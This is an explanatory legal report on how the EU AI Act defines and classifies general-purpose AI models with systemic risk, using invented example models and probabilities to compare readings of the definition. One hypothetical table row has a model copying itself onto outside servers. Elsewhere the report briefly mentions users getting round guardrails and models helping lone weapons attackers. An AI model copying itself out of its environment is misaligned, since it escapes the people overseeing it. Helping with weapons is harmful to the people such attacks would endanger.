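# The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk: capability and propagation at scale

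## How the AI Act decides which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. How strict the rules are depends largely on what a product is for. Chapter V covers the large models that other companies build their products on.

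Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do many distinct tasks and can go into many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The definition has no measurable threshold, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplied a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably counts if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total over a training run is the model's training compute. A model above the threshold may still not qualify. For example, a model that can only play chess falls outside Chapter V even if its training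 took 10²⁴ operations.

A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. There are often several other parties between the provider and the public. For example, a provider might sell access to its model to a software firm, which builds a customer-service assistant on it and sells the assistant to a bank. This sequence is the value chain, a term the Act does not define separately. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises providers. Only the Commission, not national authorities, enforces the rules in Chapter V.

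The AI Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a "significant impact on the Union market" and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The impact may come from the models' reach, roughly how many businesses and people use them, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

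The phrase about propagation suggests a defect that spreads from a model, through the products built on it, to many people. But much of the worry about advanced models concerns a single misuse or failure, such as one person using a model to make a weapon or one model failing badly once. It is unclear whether the phrase covers such harms. The question hardly comes up when a model is first classified, because most of the classification procedure doesn't involve applying the definition in Article 3(65).

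### Capability and the compute presumption

A general-purpose model is classified as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities (Article 51(1)(a)), or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (Article 51(1)(b)).

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises with each stronger release, and a model that met it two years ago may not meet it now. The Act calls for evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, which leaves room for dispute. Article 51(2) provides a simpler test by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations. That is a hundred times the compute in the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose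 model.

The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but a provider can estimate it fairly easily and early. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the moment when the model meets the condition, or when "it becomes known that it will be met". For example, a laboratory might set aside enough chips to train a model with 10²⁴ operations a day for forty days, or 4 × 10²⁵ in all. Training would reach the threshold on the tenth day, but the laboratory would know this as soon as it committed the chips. Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, mentions the advance allocation of compute for this reason. On the natural reading, the two weeks would start before training does.

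Suppose the laboratory licenses Alder to only 12 engineering firms, with about 900 employees between them. Its classification would not change. A model at four times the compute threshold is classified the same way whether it has 900 users or 900 million, because Article 51(1)(a) contains no test of reach.

The compute threshold is fixed, while the most advanced models keep improving. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations some years ago may now be far behind the frontier, yet the presumption still covers it. Developers who get more capability out of each operation can also reach the frontier with less compute. Article 51(3) empowers the Commission, and where necessary requires it, to amend the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the threshold is still 10²⁵ operations.

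### Designation, where reach comes in

The route in Article 51(1)(b) starts with the Commission and not the provider. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It must have regard to the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five of them concern the model itself:

- the number of parameters, meaning the adjustable values that training sets
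- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training, or a stand-in such as its cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, biological sequences among them
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to

The other two criteria concern the number of users. One is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no figure. Almost all of the Act's text on reach as a ground for classification is in these two criteria and the accompanying recitals.

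The threshold of 10,000 users has much less legal effect than the compute threshold of 10²⁵. Crossing the compute threshold establishes the whole condition in Article 51(1)(a), so the model is classified as carrying systemic risk. Crossing the user threshold establishes only one of seven criteria, and the Commission must still make what Recital 111 calls an overall assessment. It may well decide on other grounds. In its answers to frequent questions about AI agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive for designation.

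Birch, a second invented model, was trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, 40 per cent of the compute threshold. In the Union, 30,000 businesses have registered to use it, along with 8 million consumers. No presumption of high-impact capabilities applies, so its provider has nothing to notify unless benchmarks show that Birch matches the frontier anyway. The Commission may still presume that Birch has a high impact through its reach, because it has three times the 10,000 registered business users needed for that presumption. It would weigh this against Birch's modest scores on the other criteria and use its judgement to decide whether to designate the model. If it does, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons.

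So the heavier duties apply automatically to Alder, with 900 users, but may never apply to Birch, with 8 million. Whether that is a flaw depends on the kind of harm. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, 900 users may be enough for serious harm. By contrast, in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks created by reach are mostly risks from bias. A slight political slant or a habit of gender stereotyping does little in one conversation but may do a good deal across millions, even if the model is nowhere near the frontier. The researchers expect such harms to be less severe than the worst that frontier capabilities might bring, but think these harms are almost certainly already happening.

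They also found reach hard to count. They define it as the number of people who interact directly with a model, including through products built on it, which excludes someone who only reads an article the model wrote. A company that offers a model through a programming interface may see only one customer when that customer's product has thousands of users. They propose that everyone who serves a model above a certain volume report monthly user numbers, which the authority would add up for each model. They guess that reach should start to matter for classification somewhere in the millions of users. Annex XIII instead counts registered businesses to which the model "has been made available", so a business that signed up and never came back would seem to count as much as a bank that runs its call centre on the model.

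Designating Birch would also create a legal puzzle. Its provider would have to assess systemic risks, but Article 3(65) ties those to high-impact capabilities, which Birch by assumption lacks. On a strict reading, the provider would have no systemic risk to assess. The European Commission seems to read the definition less strictly. On a question-and-answer page, it describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", and cites Article 3(65) for this. That reading would explain how a model could be designated for its reach, though the article's text offers little support for including "other models".

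### Whether capability alone is enough

Suppose Alder has high-impact capabilities, but nothing it could do would meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Is it still a systemic-risk model?

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be classified as carrying systemic risk. They accept that Article 51 appears at first glance to make capability sufficient, but argue that this would cover any frontier model, even one whose near-perfect guardrails kept it from posing a systemic risk. They instead read the rules together and in light of their purpose, and conclude that the model must also exhibit systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, including propagation.

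The wording of Article 51(1) suggests that high-impact capabilities are enough to make a model a systemic-risk model, whatever its reach. A model "shall be classified" as one if it meets "any" of the article's conditions, and high-impact capabilities are one of those conditions. The recitals support this reading. Under Recital 112, a model that meets the threshold for high-impact capabilities should be presumed to be a systemic-risk model. Under Recital 111, a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact through its reach. Recitals are not binding as articles are, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

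Article 52 mostly settles the matter, and each side is partly right. A provider notifying the Commission may argue that "exceptionally", and "due to its specific characteristics", its model presents no systemic risks although it meets the capability condition. This would be meaningless if high-impact capabilities and systemic risk were the same thing, so Hacker and colleagues are right that the definition still matters. But the provider must prove its case. If its arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them and the classification stands. Hacker and colleagues focus on what a model must exhibit and say little about who must prove it, which is likely to matter more in practice. Evidence about how a new frontier model could be misused is usually limited, and under Article 52 that leaves the model classified.

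Their guardrail example is also weaker than it looks, because guardrails can fail and users keep finding ways around them. If good guardrails exempted a provider's model from classification, the provider would also lose the duty to test whether they still worked. A provider whose model was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and still performs far below the frontier would seem to have a better case, since it can point to something in the model itself. Alder's provider might argue that 12 customers are too few for anything to propagate at scale. But the exemption depends on the model's "specific characteristics", and a customer list is arguably a fact about the business, not the model. The list could also be ten times as long by the spring.

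Hacker and colleagues would prefer the law to separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models carry extra duties. That choice could rest openly on compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size, as a decision about where to focus regulatory effort, without implying that other models are harmless. They point out that a model can currently lose its systemic-risk status merely because newer models overtake it, even though its risks and uses have not changed.

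### What classification brings

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Open-source models enjoy some exemptions from the documentation duties, which fall away if the model carries systemic risk. For providers of systemic-risk models, Article 55 adds four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks
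- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- to maintain adequate cybersecurity

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

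The definition in Article 3(65) starts to matter once a model has been classified, because the duties to evaluate, assess and mitigate cover only systemic risks. If a provider concludes that a certain harm is not specific to frontier capabilities, or cannot propagate at scale across the value chain, Article 55 does not oblige it to look for that harm or guard against it, even if nobody disputes the model's classification. For example, after Alder's provider has accepted that Alder is a systemic-risk model, it still needs the definition to determine whether help for a lone bomb-maker among those 900 users belongs in the risk assessment.

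Article 55 covers risks that stem from developing a model, which does not fit easily with the idea of propagation through the value chain. A model still in the laboratory has no customers, and so has no value chain, or at most a prospective one.

Incident reporting uses a different test. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The harm does not have to spread, so a single death is enough. A provider could therefore have to report a death from a kind of harm that, on a narrow reading of Article 3(65), it never had to assess.

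### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) lists the powers that came into force on that date: to demand documents and information (Article 91), to evaluate models and require access to them (Article 92), to order corrective measures (Article 93) and to impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to answer an information request is itself grounds for a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as EUbusiness reported in *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

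The strongest measure is to take a model off the market. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the events at the laboratories as the rules' first test.

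The definition could be litigated if the Commission tried to fine a provider for failing to assess a risk. The Commission would have to maintain that the risk was systemic, and the provider could answer that it was not, because it could not propagate at scale or had no link to frontier capabilities. The Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on its 2025 guidelines, but these bind nobody else, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The introduction to the guidelines summarises systemic risks as risks that are specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the Union market. It omits the clause about propagation across the value chain. A short introduction is weak evidence of a legal position, but a provider's lawyers would be sure to invoke the clause.

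The EU amended the Act just before the powers took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Among many other changes, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It left Article 3(65), Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII unchanged, and its changes for general-purpose models were peripheral. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity through an implementing act. It publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and a recital adds that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity. The AI Office gets a right to adequate resources. With some exceptions, it also becomes the exclusive supervisor of AI systems built on a model developed by the same provider or a company in its group, and of AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

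The Omnibus also restated the list of matters on which the Commission may legislate by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The list includes the compute threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII, including the figure of 10,000 business users. The definition of systemic risk is not on the list, so changing its words about propagation would require a new regulation from Parliament and the Council.

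## What the words of the definition require

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk tied to high-impact capabilities, to an impact on the Union market and to spread across the value chain. Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

A lawyer could read each of these phrases in more than one way. The choice of reading rarely matters for a flaw that appears in a thousand products at once, but it can determine whether the risk of a single attack by one person counts as systemic.

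### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

Few dangers are entirely new with the latest models, since older models can already help a little with hacking, disinformation and even bioterrorism. Which risks the definition covers therefore depends heavily on the word "specific", for which Hacker and colleagues set out three possible meanings.

Under the narrowest reading, which one could call the category reading, a type of risk is specific only if less advanced models do not pose it at all. Under the level reading, older models may pose the same type of risk, but the most advanced models must pose markedly more of it, counting probability and severity together. Under the possession reading, a risk is specific if it comes from abilities the most advanced models have, even if every other model has them too. For example, the ability to produce fluent text creates a risk of fluent falsehoods.

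The table uses invented figures to show how much the readings differ. For each event, it gives the chance that an older model causes it within a year and the chance that a newer model does. The damage would be the same whichever model caused it.

| Event | Older model | Newer model | Category reading | Level reading | Possession reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone follows the model's advice and releases poison gas | 0.1% | 0.6% | not specific | specific | specific |
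| Fraudsters steal €100 million with emails the model wrote | 20% | 21% | not specific | not specific | specific |
| The model copies itself onto outside servers | 0% | 0.2% | specific | specific | specific |

The level reading excludes the fraud, even though it is by far the most likely of the three events. Hacker and colleagues accept that, on this reading, a risk does not count if older and newer models pose it to roughly the same degree, however high it is.

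They conclude, with some regret, that the level reading prevails. Because the Act defines risk as probability combined with severity, one model can pose more of the same risk than another. Under Recital 110, the Act's main commentary on the term, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities", which also suggests that risk is a matter of degree. Their example is weapons. Old and new models may both help an attacker, but the risk qualifies if the new ones improve the attacker's chances significantly more.

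Hacker and colleagues would have preferred the possession reading, since it would cover large-scale discrimination and false information, but they find that the rest of the framework weighs against it. The Code of Practice ties systemic risk to narrower capabilities, such as offensive hacking. They find the same assumption in paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models and exclude generic skills like generating text. Article 51 also uses benchmarks and training compute to test for these capabilities, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough to qualify.

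This is persuasive, but it leaves open which models to compare. Suppose the yearly chance of a gas attack rises across five successive models from 0.10 per cent to 0.15, 0.23, 0.34 and 0.51 per cent. Each model is only about 50 per cent more dangerous than the one before, which its provider might call insignificant, yet the last is five times as dangerous as the first. Article 3(64) treats the most advanced models as a group, so it makes sense to compare a model with those outside the group rather than with its predecessor. However, the Act does not specify where the group ends.

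The comparison also shifts over time. If a still newer model raises the chance of a gas attack to 3 per cent, the unchanged 0.6 per cent may no longer count as specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem", and add that if progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced.

Attackers would switch from the older model to the stronger one only if the stronger one were as easy to misuse. If its provider guards it well, or sells it only to a few vetted customers, the older model remains the attacker's best tool and can still add danger. The fixed compute threshold reduces the problem, because the older model would normally keep its classification. Its provider could still argue that this risk had dropped out of the definition and that the provider no longer had to assess it.

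None of the three readings depends on how many people misuse a model. The whole 0.6 per cent could come from lone attackers, so the word "specific" does not exclude a one-off attack.

### Impact on the Union market

An impact on the Union market can be read economically, as an impact on trade, prices and business. On that reading, an attack on an election or on the rights of a minority would count only to the extent that it did economic damage. This reading has some support, because the Act has its roots in product-safety law and rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market.

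Hacker and colleagues prefer a wider reading, in which the market is a legal order founded partly on fundamental rights, so damage to those rights is itself damage to the market. They point out that under Article 3(65) the impact may be due to negative effects on fundamental rights. The Act also aims to protect those rights, and its list of high-risk uses in Annex III goes well beyond commerce. They admit that the wording is not conclusive, because it still requires an impact on the market as well as the negative effects.

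The opening recitals support the wider reading a little. Recital 1 gives the Act's purpose as improving the functioning of the internal market, but couples it with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 5 lists physical, psychological and societal harm alongside economic harm. A single harm could also affect the market in the strictly economic sense. Recital 3 describes diverging national rules as a threat to the internal market because they can stop AI products from circulating freely. If one government reacted to an attack by banning a model and its neighbours did not, products containing that model would face this obstacle.

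Suppose someone follows a model's advice and releases poison gas in a railway station, killing forty people. On the economic reading, a closed station and a few weeks of lost trade would have little effect on a market of some 450 million people. On the wider reading, the deaths count directly as a harm to public safety, though a court would still have to find the impact "significant", and the Act sets no figure for that. On either reading, the provider has to assess the risk before any attack happens, so the relevant number is how many people such an attack could foreseeably kill, which may be far more than forty.

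Hacker and colleagues would prefer to delete the market condition because they consider the list of negative effects a sufficient filter. While the condition remains, they want guidelines or a new recital to confirm the wider reading.

The word "or" does more to bring a one-off attack within the definition than either reading of "market". The impact may be due to the models' reach or to negative effects, and either is enough. For reach, Ukrow (2025), in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, a German legal commentary on the Act, relies on the presumption in Annex XIII, which begins at 10,000 registered business users. No minimum number of users applies to negative effects. Alder, the invented model with 900 users, could therefore meet the impact condition because of what a single user might do, but would almost certainly fail it if the definition required both reach and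 negative effects.

A risk is by definition a risk of harm, so a model can hardly pose a systemic risk just by being popular. This holds even though, on a literal reading, an impact due to reach need not be harmful, and Ukrow writes of "positive or negative" impacts on the market.

The negative effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a risk can qualify before any attack has happened. It also seems not to matter whether the attacker breaks the provider's terms of use or the criminal law. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour. That definition is only limited evidence because it applies to AI systems and not to models, but it would be odd if "reasonably foreseeable" excluded deliberate misuse later in the same article.

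### "Propagated at scale across the value chain"

Diseases propagate, and so do shock waves through rock and plants from cuttings. The definition could have any of these pictures behind it.

On a contagion reading, the harm passes from one victim to others, as when an infected computer infects the next. On a copying reading, the capability or flaw spreads with the model into every product that contains it. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread in the AI Act this way, calling it "vertical" because it runs down into the services and applications that firms build on a model, unlike the "horizontal" spread among the users of an online platform. On a ripple reading, the consequences of a single event spread outward from the place where it happened.

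The readings give different results for the gas attack in the station. The attack does not meet the definition on the contagion reading, because the gas harms only the people who breathe it and does not spread from them to others. An infectious disease would meet that reading, but it would spread through people, who are not ordinarily called a value chain.

On the copying reading, the capability behind an attack spreads, even though the attack itself does not. Suppose 300 companies have built assistants on the model, and each assistant will give the same advice about poison gas to someone who phrases the request cleverly. An attacker could use any of the 300. The condition is therefore satisfied before any attack, even if none ever takes place.

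On the ripple reading, whether the harm propagates at scale depends on what happens afterwards. Forty deaths might close a rail network for a day, or they might set off copycat attacks and keep people away from stations across half a continent. Very little of this would spread through the value chain. Some would if the 300 companies had to switch off their assistants while the provider looked for the fault, and their customers lost the service.

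The words "across the value chain" make natural sense only on the copying reading, but nearly every risk seems to satisfy the propagation clause under it. Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose only if it "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications", so the capabilities of any such model can travel down the value chain, and the clause adds almost nothing. It might still exclude a fault in the provider's own chat website, which customers do not receive with the model. But courts are reluctant to treat words in a statute as redundant, and a provider's lawyers would say that the legislators must have meant to exclude more than that.

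"At scale" could require spread to more than a handful of products. But the Act gives no number here either, and it says "can be propagated", so the spread only has to be possible. Alder's short customer list therefore does not obviously take it outside the clause.

Ukrow also stresses that the potential to spread is enough, and warns that a strict standard would deprive Articles 51 onwards of their practical effect. Ukrow therefore proposes presuming that this potential exists if a risk meets the rest of the definition, and notes that this leaves the Commission considerable discretion when it designates a model. The legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst had proposed another way of loosening the clause, by counting effects on single levels of the value chain, but in Ukrow's view the wording rules that out.

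The presumption is not in the text, although it would be workable and would remove the problem for a one-off attack. The legislators wrote presumptions where they wanted them, as they did for training compute and for the 10,000 business users. The copying reading gives nearly the same result from the Act's own words, so it is probably the safer argument to take to court.

### What has to spread: the English, French and German texts

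This report has so far described the thing that spreads as a harm, a capability or a set of consequences. In the English text published by the European Commission, the words "that can be propagated" come straight after the list of negative effects. Grammatically, they could refer to those effects, to the "significant impact" before them, or to the "risk" at the start of the sentence. The English wording doesn't show which, because neither "that" nor "can" changes with gender or number.

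French grammar does help. The French text has *pouvant être propagé*, "able to be propagated", with the participle in the masculine singular. The French word for risk, *risque*, is masculine singular. The word for impact, *incidence*, is feminine and would need *propagée*. The negative effects, *effets*, are plural and would need *propagés*. So in French the risk must be able to spread. (The market is masculine singular too, but nobody propagates a market.)

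The German text leads to a different reading. Its closing clause begins with *die* and ends with the plural verb *können*, so it cannot refer to *Risiko*, which is singular. The plural nouns it could sensibly refer to are *Auswirkungen*, the impacts on the Union market, and *Folgen*, the negative effects. The clause comes directly after the phrase about impacts, and Ukrow takes it to refer to them.

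Two smaller differences fit the same pattern. In English and French, something "can be propagated", as if a person or a firm passed it on, while in German the impacts "can spread", apparently on their own. The German also requires that they can spread across the *gesamte* (entire) value chain, where the English has only "across". The French text therefore fits a risk that each firm passes on with the model, while the German comes closer to describing consequences that spread outward.

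The difference between the French and German texts matters for the attack in the station. Under the French text, the risk of such an attack spreads with the model into 300 products, so the condition is met. Under the German text, a provider could argue that the condition is not met, because forty deaths do not spread from a model developer to a software firm to a bank. The best answer is that the German clause also covers possible impacts. The impacts to consider are those of the risk as a whole, including attacks that could start from any of the 300 products, and these can arise all along the chain. That argument is reasonable, but it takes more steps than the French text requires.

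A German provider could not rely on the German text alone, because all 24 official language versions of an EU regulation are equally authentic. When the versions diverge, the Court of Justice interprets the provision according to the purpose and general scheme of the rules it belongs to. That purpose is easiest to find in the recitals.

### What Recital 110 adds

Recital 110 contains the strongest textual support for covering single events. Its list of risks that need attention ends with the risk that "a particular event could lead to a chain reaction" whose effects might reach an entire city, an entire field of activity or an entire community. This wording refers to a single event, and a city is much smaller than the Union market.

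Other items in the list also fit a lone misuser or a single failure. The recital mentions intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, where a model does not do what people want. It also mentions that models can lower the "barriers to entry" for developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which may enable a single person who could not have developed them before. The potential to remove a model's guardrails is among the factors that influence systemic risk. The list also includes major accidents, which are usually single events.

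Because the passage about a particular event mentions a chain reaction, a provider could argue that it covers a single event only if that event sets off others. On that reading, an attack that kills forty people and ends there would not qualify. The passage about weapons has no such condition, so it is the better one to cite for a lone attacker, even though the passage about a particular event looks more apt at first.

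The recital is also broader than the article. It lists the dissemination of false or discriminatory content as a systemic risk without requiring that the most advanced models make it any worse. On the level reading of "specific", much of that content would fall outside Article 3(65), so a risk listed in the recital does not necessarily meet the definition. Part of the list also records only what "international approaches have so far identified" as needing attention, which is a looser test than whether the Act covers a risk.

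The Court of Justice has long held that a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot justify departing from the article or reading it in a way clearly contrary to its wording. Article 3(65) is ambiguous about what spreads and how, so the recital can help choose between its possible meanings. If the article plainly required harm to pass from victim to victim, the recital could not extend it to an attack whose harm stopped with its first victims.

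Recital 110 is strong evidence against the contagion reading, since it would make little sense to list lower barriers to chemical weapons as a systemic risk if only contagious harms counted. It is less clear whether the recital favours copying or ripples. Its mention of a chain reaction suggests ripples, but the article refers to the value chain and the recital does not. One reading consistent with both is that the capability spreads across the value chain, and a single use of it may then cause the harm. On that reading, one person's attack can be a systemic risk, provided the model that made it possible can end up in many products.

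Some people will dispute that reading, and a court may not rule on it for years. On any reading, applying the definition to a case means answering four questions. The third and fourth need separate answers because a harm can spread widely outside the value chain.

1. Is the risk specific to the most advanced capabilities? On the level reading, the most advanced models must make the harm markedly more likely or more severe than other models do.
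2. Is the impact significant? Either reach or foreseeable negative effects can supply it, and the answer may depend on whether "Union market" has its economic or its wider meaning.
3. Does something spread at scale, or could it? Whoever answers yes has to name the thing that spreads: the harm, the capability or flaw, or the consequences of one event.
4. Is the value chain the route, running from the provider through the products that contain the model to the people who use them?

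## What the definition took from platform and financial law

Article 3(65) does not specify what has to spread, so the origin of its wording may help. A common account traces the phrase about propagation to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which used the term systemic risk before the AI Act did. If that account is right, propagation probably means roughly what it means on a social network, where a harmful post passes quickly from one user to thousands of others. An attack by one person with a model's help does not look much like that kind of spread.

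The drafts of the AI Act barely support this account. The definition's wording on harmful effects and its emphasis on user numbers very probably came from the DSA, but the phrase about the value chain seems to have come from elsewhere.

### Systemic risk on platforms

The DSA reserves its heaviest duties for very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the Union, about a tenth of its population. It does so because of their reach. According to the *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) by the European Board for Digital Services, where the Commission and national regulators coordinate, the services with the widest reach have the most potential to affect their users.

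Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), providers of these services must assess "any systemic risks in the Union" that stem from the design, functioning or use of the service. They must do so at least once a year, and again before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 then requires them to take mitigation measures. Article 34 lists four categories of risk:

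- the dissemination of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

The DSA does not define systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues describe its four categories of risk as a non-exhaustive list that serves as a definition. The AI Act defines systemic risk with a seemingly closed list of harms, but Palumbo (2026) points out in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that the last item, negative effects on society as a whole, leaves the list nearly as open as the DSA's.

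Article 34(2) of the DSA, which legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* reproduces, requires providers to consider the "amplification and potentially rapid and wide dissemination of illegal content". Recital 80 links the systemic character of illegal content to how fast and how far it can spread, for example through accounts with a very wide reach. The DSA usually calls this "dissemination", and Articles 33 to 35 use neither "propagate" nor "value chain". "Value chain" does appear in Article 46, on voluntary codes for online advertising, where it refers to the businesses that trade advertising space.

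Zalando, a German fashion retailer, and Amazon each asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul their designation under the DSA. Zalando lost on 3 September 2025 (Case T-348/23). It could not separate the customers who saw outside sellers' listings from those who did not, so the Court let the Commission count all of its more than 83 million users. The Court also rejected the argument that the designation was disproportionate, reasoning that marketplaces with more than 45 million users can help to sell dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the Union's population. Amazon lost on 19 November 2025 (Case T-367/23). The Court held that the legislators had made no manifest error in thinking that marketplaces of this size can pose systemic risks. Both companies said they would appeal.

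The Commission did not have to show in either case that the marketplace was dangerous, because exceeding 45 million users was enough for designation. Under the AI Act, no number of users is enough by itself, and even 10,000 registered business users only help the Commission make a case for designation. The judgments therefore show how much reach matters in EU platform law, but they do little to clarify what it means for a risk to propagate.

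### Systemic risk in finance

The term "systemic risk" is older in finance than in platform law. Hacker and colleagues trace it to the economic literature of the 1980s and 1990s, which mostly used it for shocks that spread through a market and damage many institutions. The EU put the term into law after the 2008 financial crisis. The 2010 regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy".

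Hacker and colleagues also quote two academic definitions. Kaufman and Scott contrast "breakdowns in an entire system" with the breakdown of individual parts. Schwarcz describes a single event that sets off "successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets".

Suppose a bank collapses owing €6 billion to a second bank, which has €5 billion of capital to absorb the loss. The second bank fails too, and its unpaid debt of €4 billion bankrupts a third bank, which has €3 billion of capital. If the second bank had started with €9 billion, it would have lost two thirds of its capital but survived, and the third bank would have lost nothing. The first bank's collapse is the same size in both cases, but it is a systemic event only when it makes the other banks fail.

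In the financial sense of the term, a single event can create systemic risk if its losses spread. The number of people hurt by the first failure matters much less. A bank that cheated ten million customers would do great harm, but it would not create systemic risk unless other institutions or markets failed as a result. The DSA's threshold depends on the number of users, not on whether losses spread.

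Institutions can also fail together without one failure causing another, for example because they all hold the same bad asset. Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) quotes more of Kaufman and Scott's definition, in which correlated movements among most or all parts of the system are the evidence of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues describe a similar danger in AI, when hundreds of products rely on one model and all inherit its errors. This is close to the copying reading, in which a flaw spreads with the model into the products that contain it. The chain of failing banks is closer to the ripple reading, in which the consequences of one event spread outward. Financial law therefore does not settle which reading is right, even if the AI Act's drafters had it in mind.

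Carey argues that the AI Act changed the concept of systemic risk when adopting it. In banking, the danger comes from connections inside the financial system, whereas the risks of general-purpose models also arise outside the technology, where a model affects elections, hospitals or other parts of society. Article 3(65) also does not name a system that might break down, unless the Union market is meant to be one.

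### How the wording changed between October 2023 and July 2024

The concept of systemic risk entered the AI Act late. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the three institutions began their final negotiations, known as trilogues, in June 2023. Before the trilogue of 24 October 2023, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a plan with three tiers, summarised by the French AI association Hub France IA (2024). The first covered all foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models. The second covered very capable models, identified by training compute. The third covered widely used general-purpose systems, identified by the number of registered business or retail users.

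The third tier drew the most from platform law. Techzine's *AI Act takes shape*, citing Bloomberg, put the tier's threshold at 10,000 professional customers or 45 million end users. The DSA also uses the 45 million figure, and Gulf News described the tiered plan as similar to that law's approach.

Google objected to the third tier in a lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It accepted that wider use can make known harms more probable, but argued that harmful capabilities drive risk, "not scale alone". A system with few users might have large consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors. Malicious users will look for a tool that suits them whether or not it is popular, while millions of others may use a model for trivial tasks. Google had a commercial interest in avoiding a tier based on user numbers,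 but its point about malicious users is sound and is one of the main reasons a reach requirement is poorly suited to the risk from a lone attacker. Google also opposed a compute threshold, which the legislators adopted anyway.

The negotiations then stalled. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, reported that the Parliament wanted binding requirements, the Commission had proposed two tiers, and the Council was divided. Spain also favoured two tiers, but France, Germany and Italy wanted what they called mandatory self-regulation.

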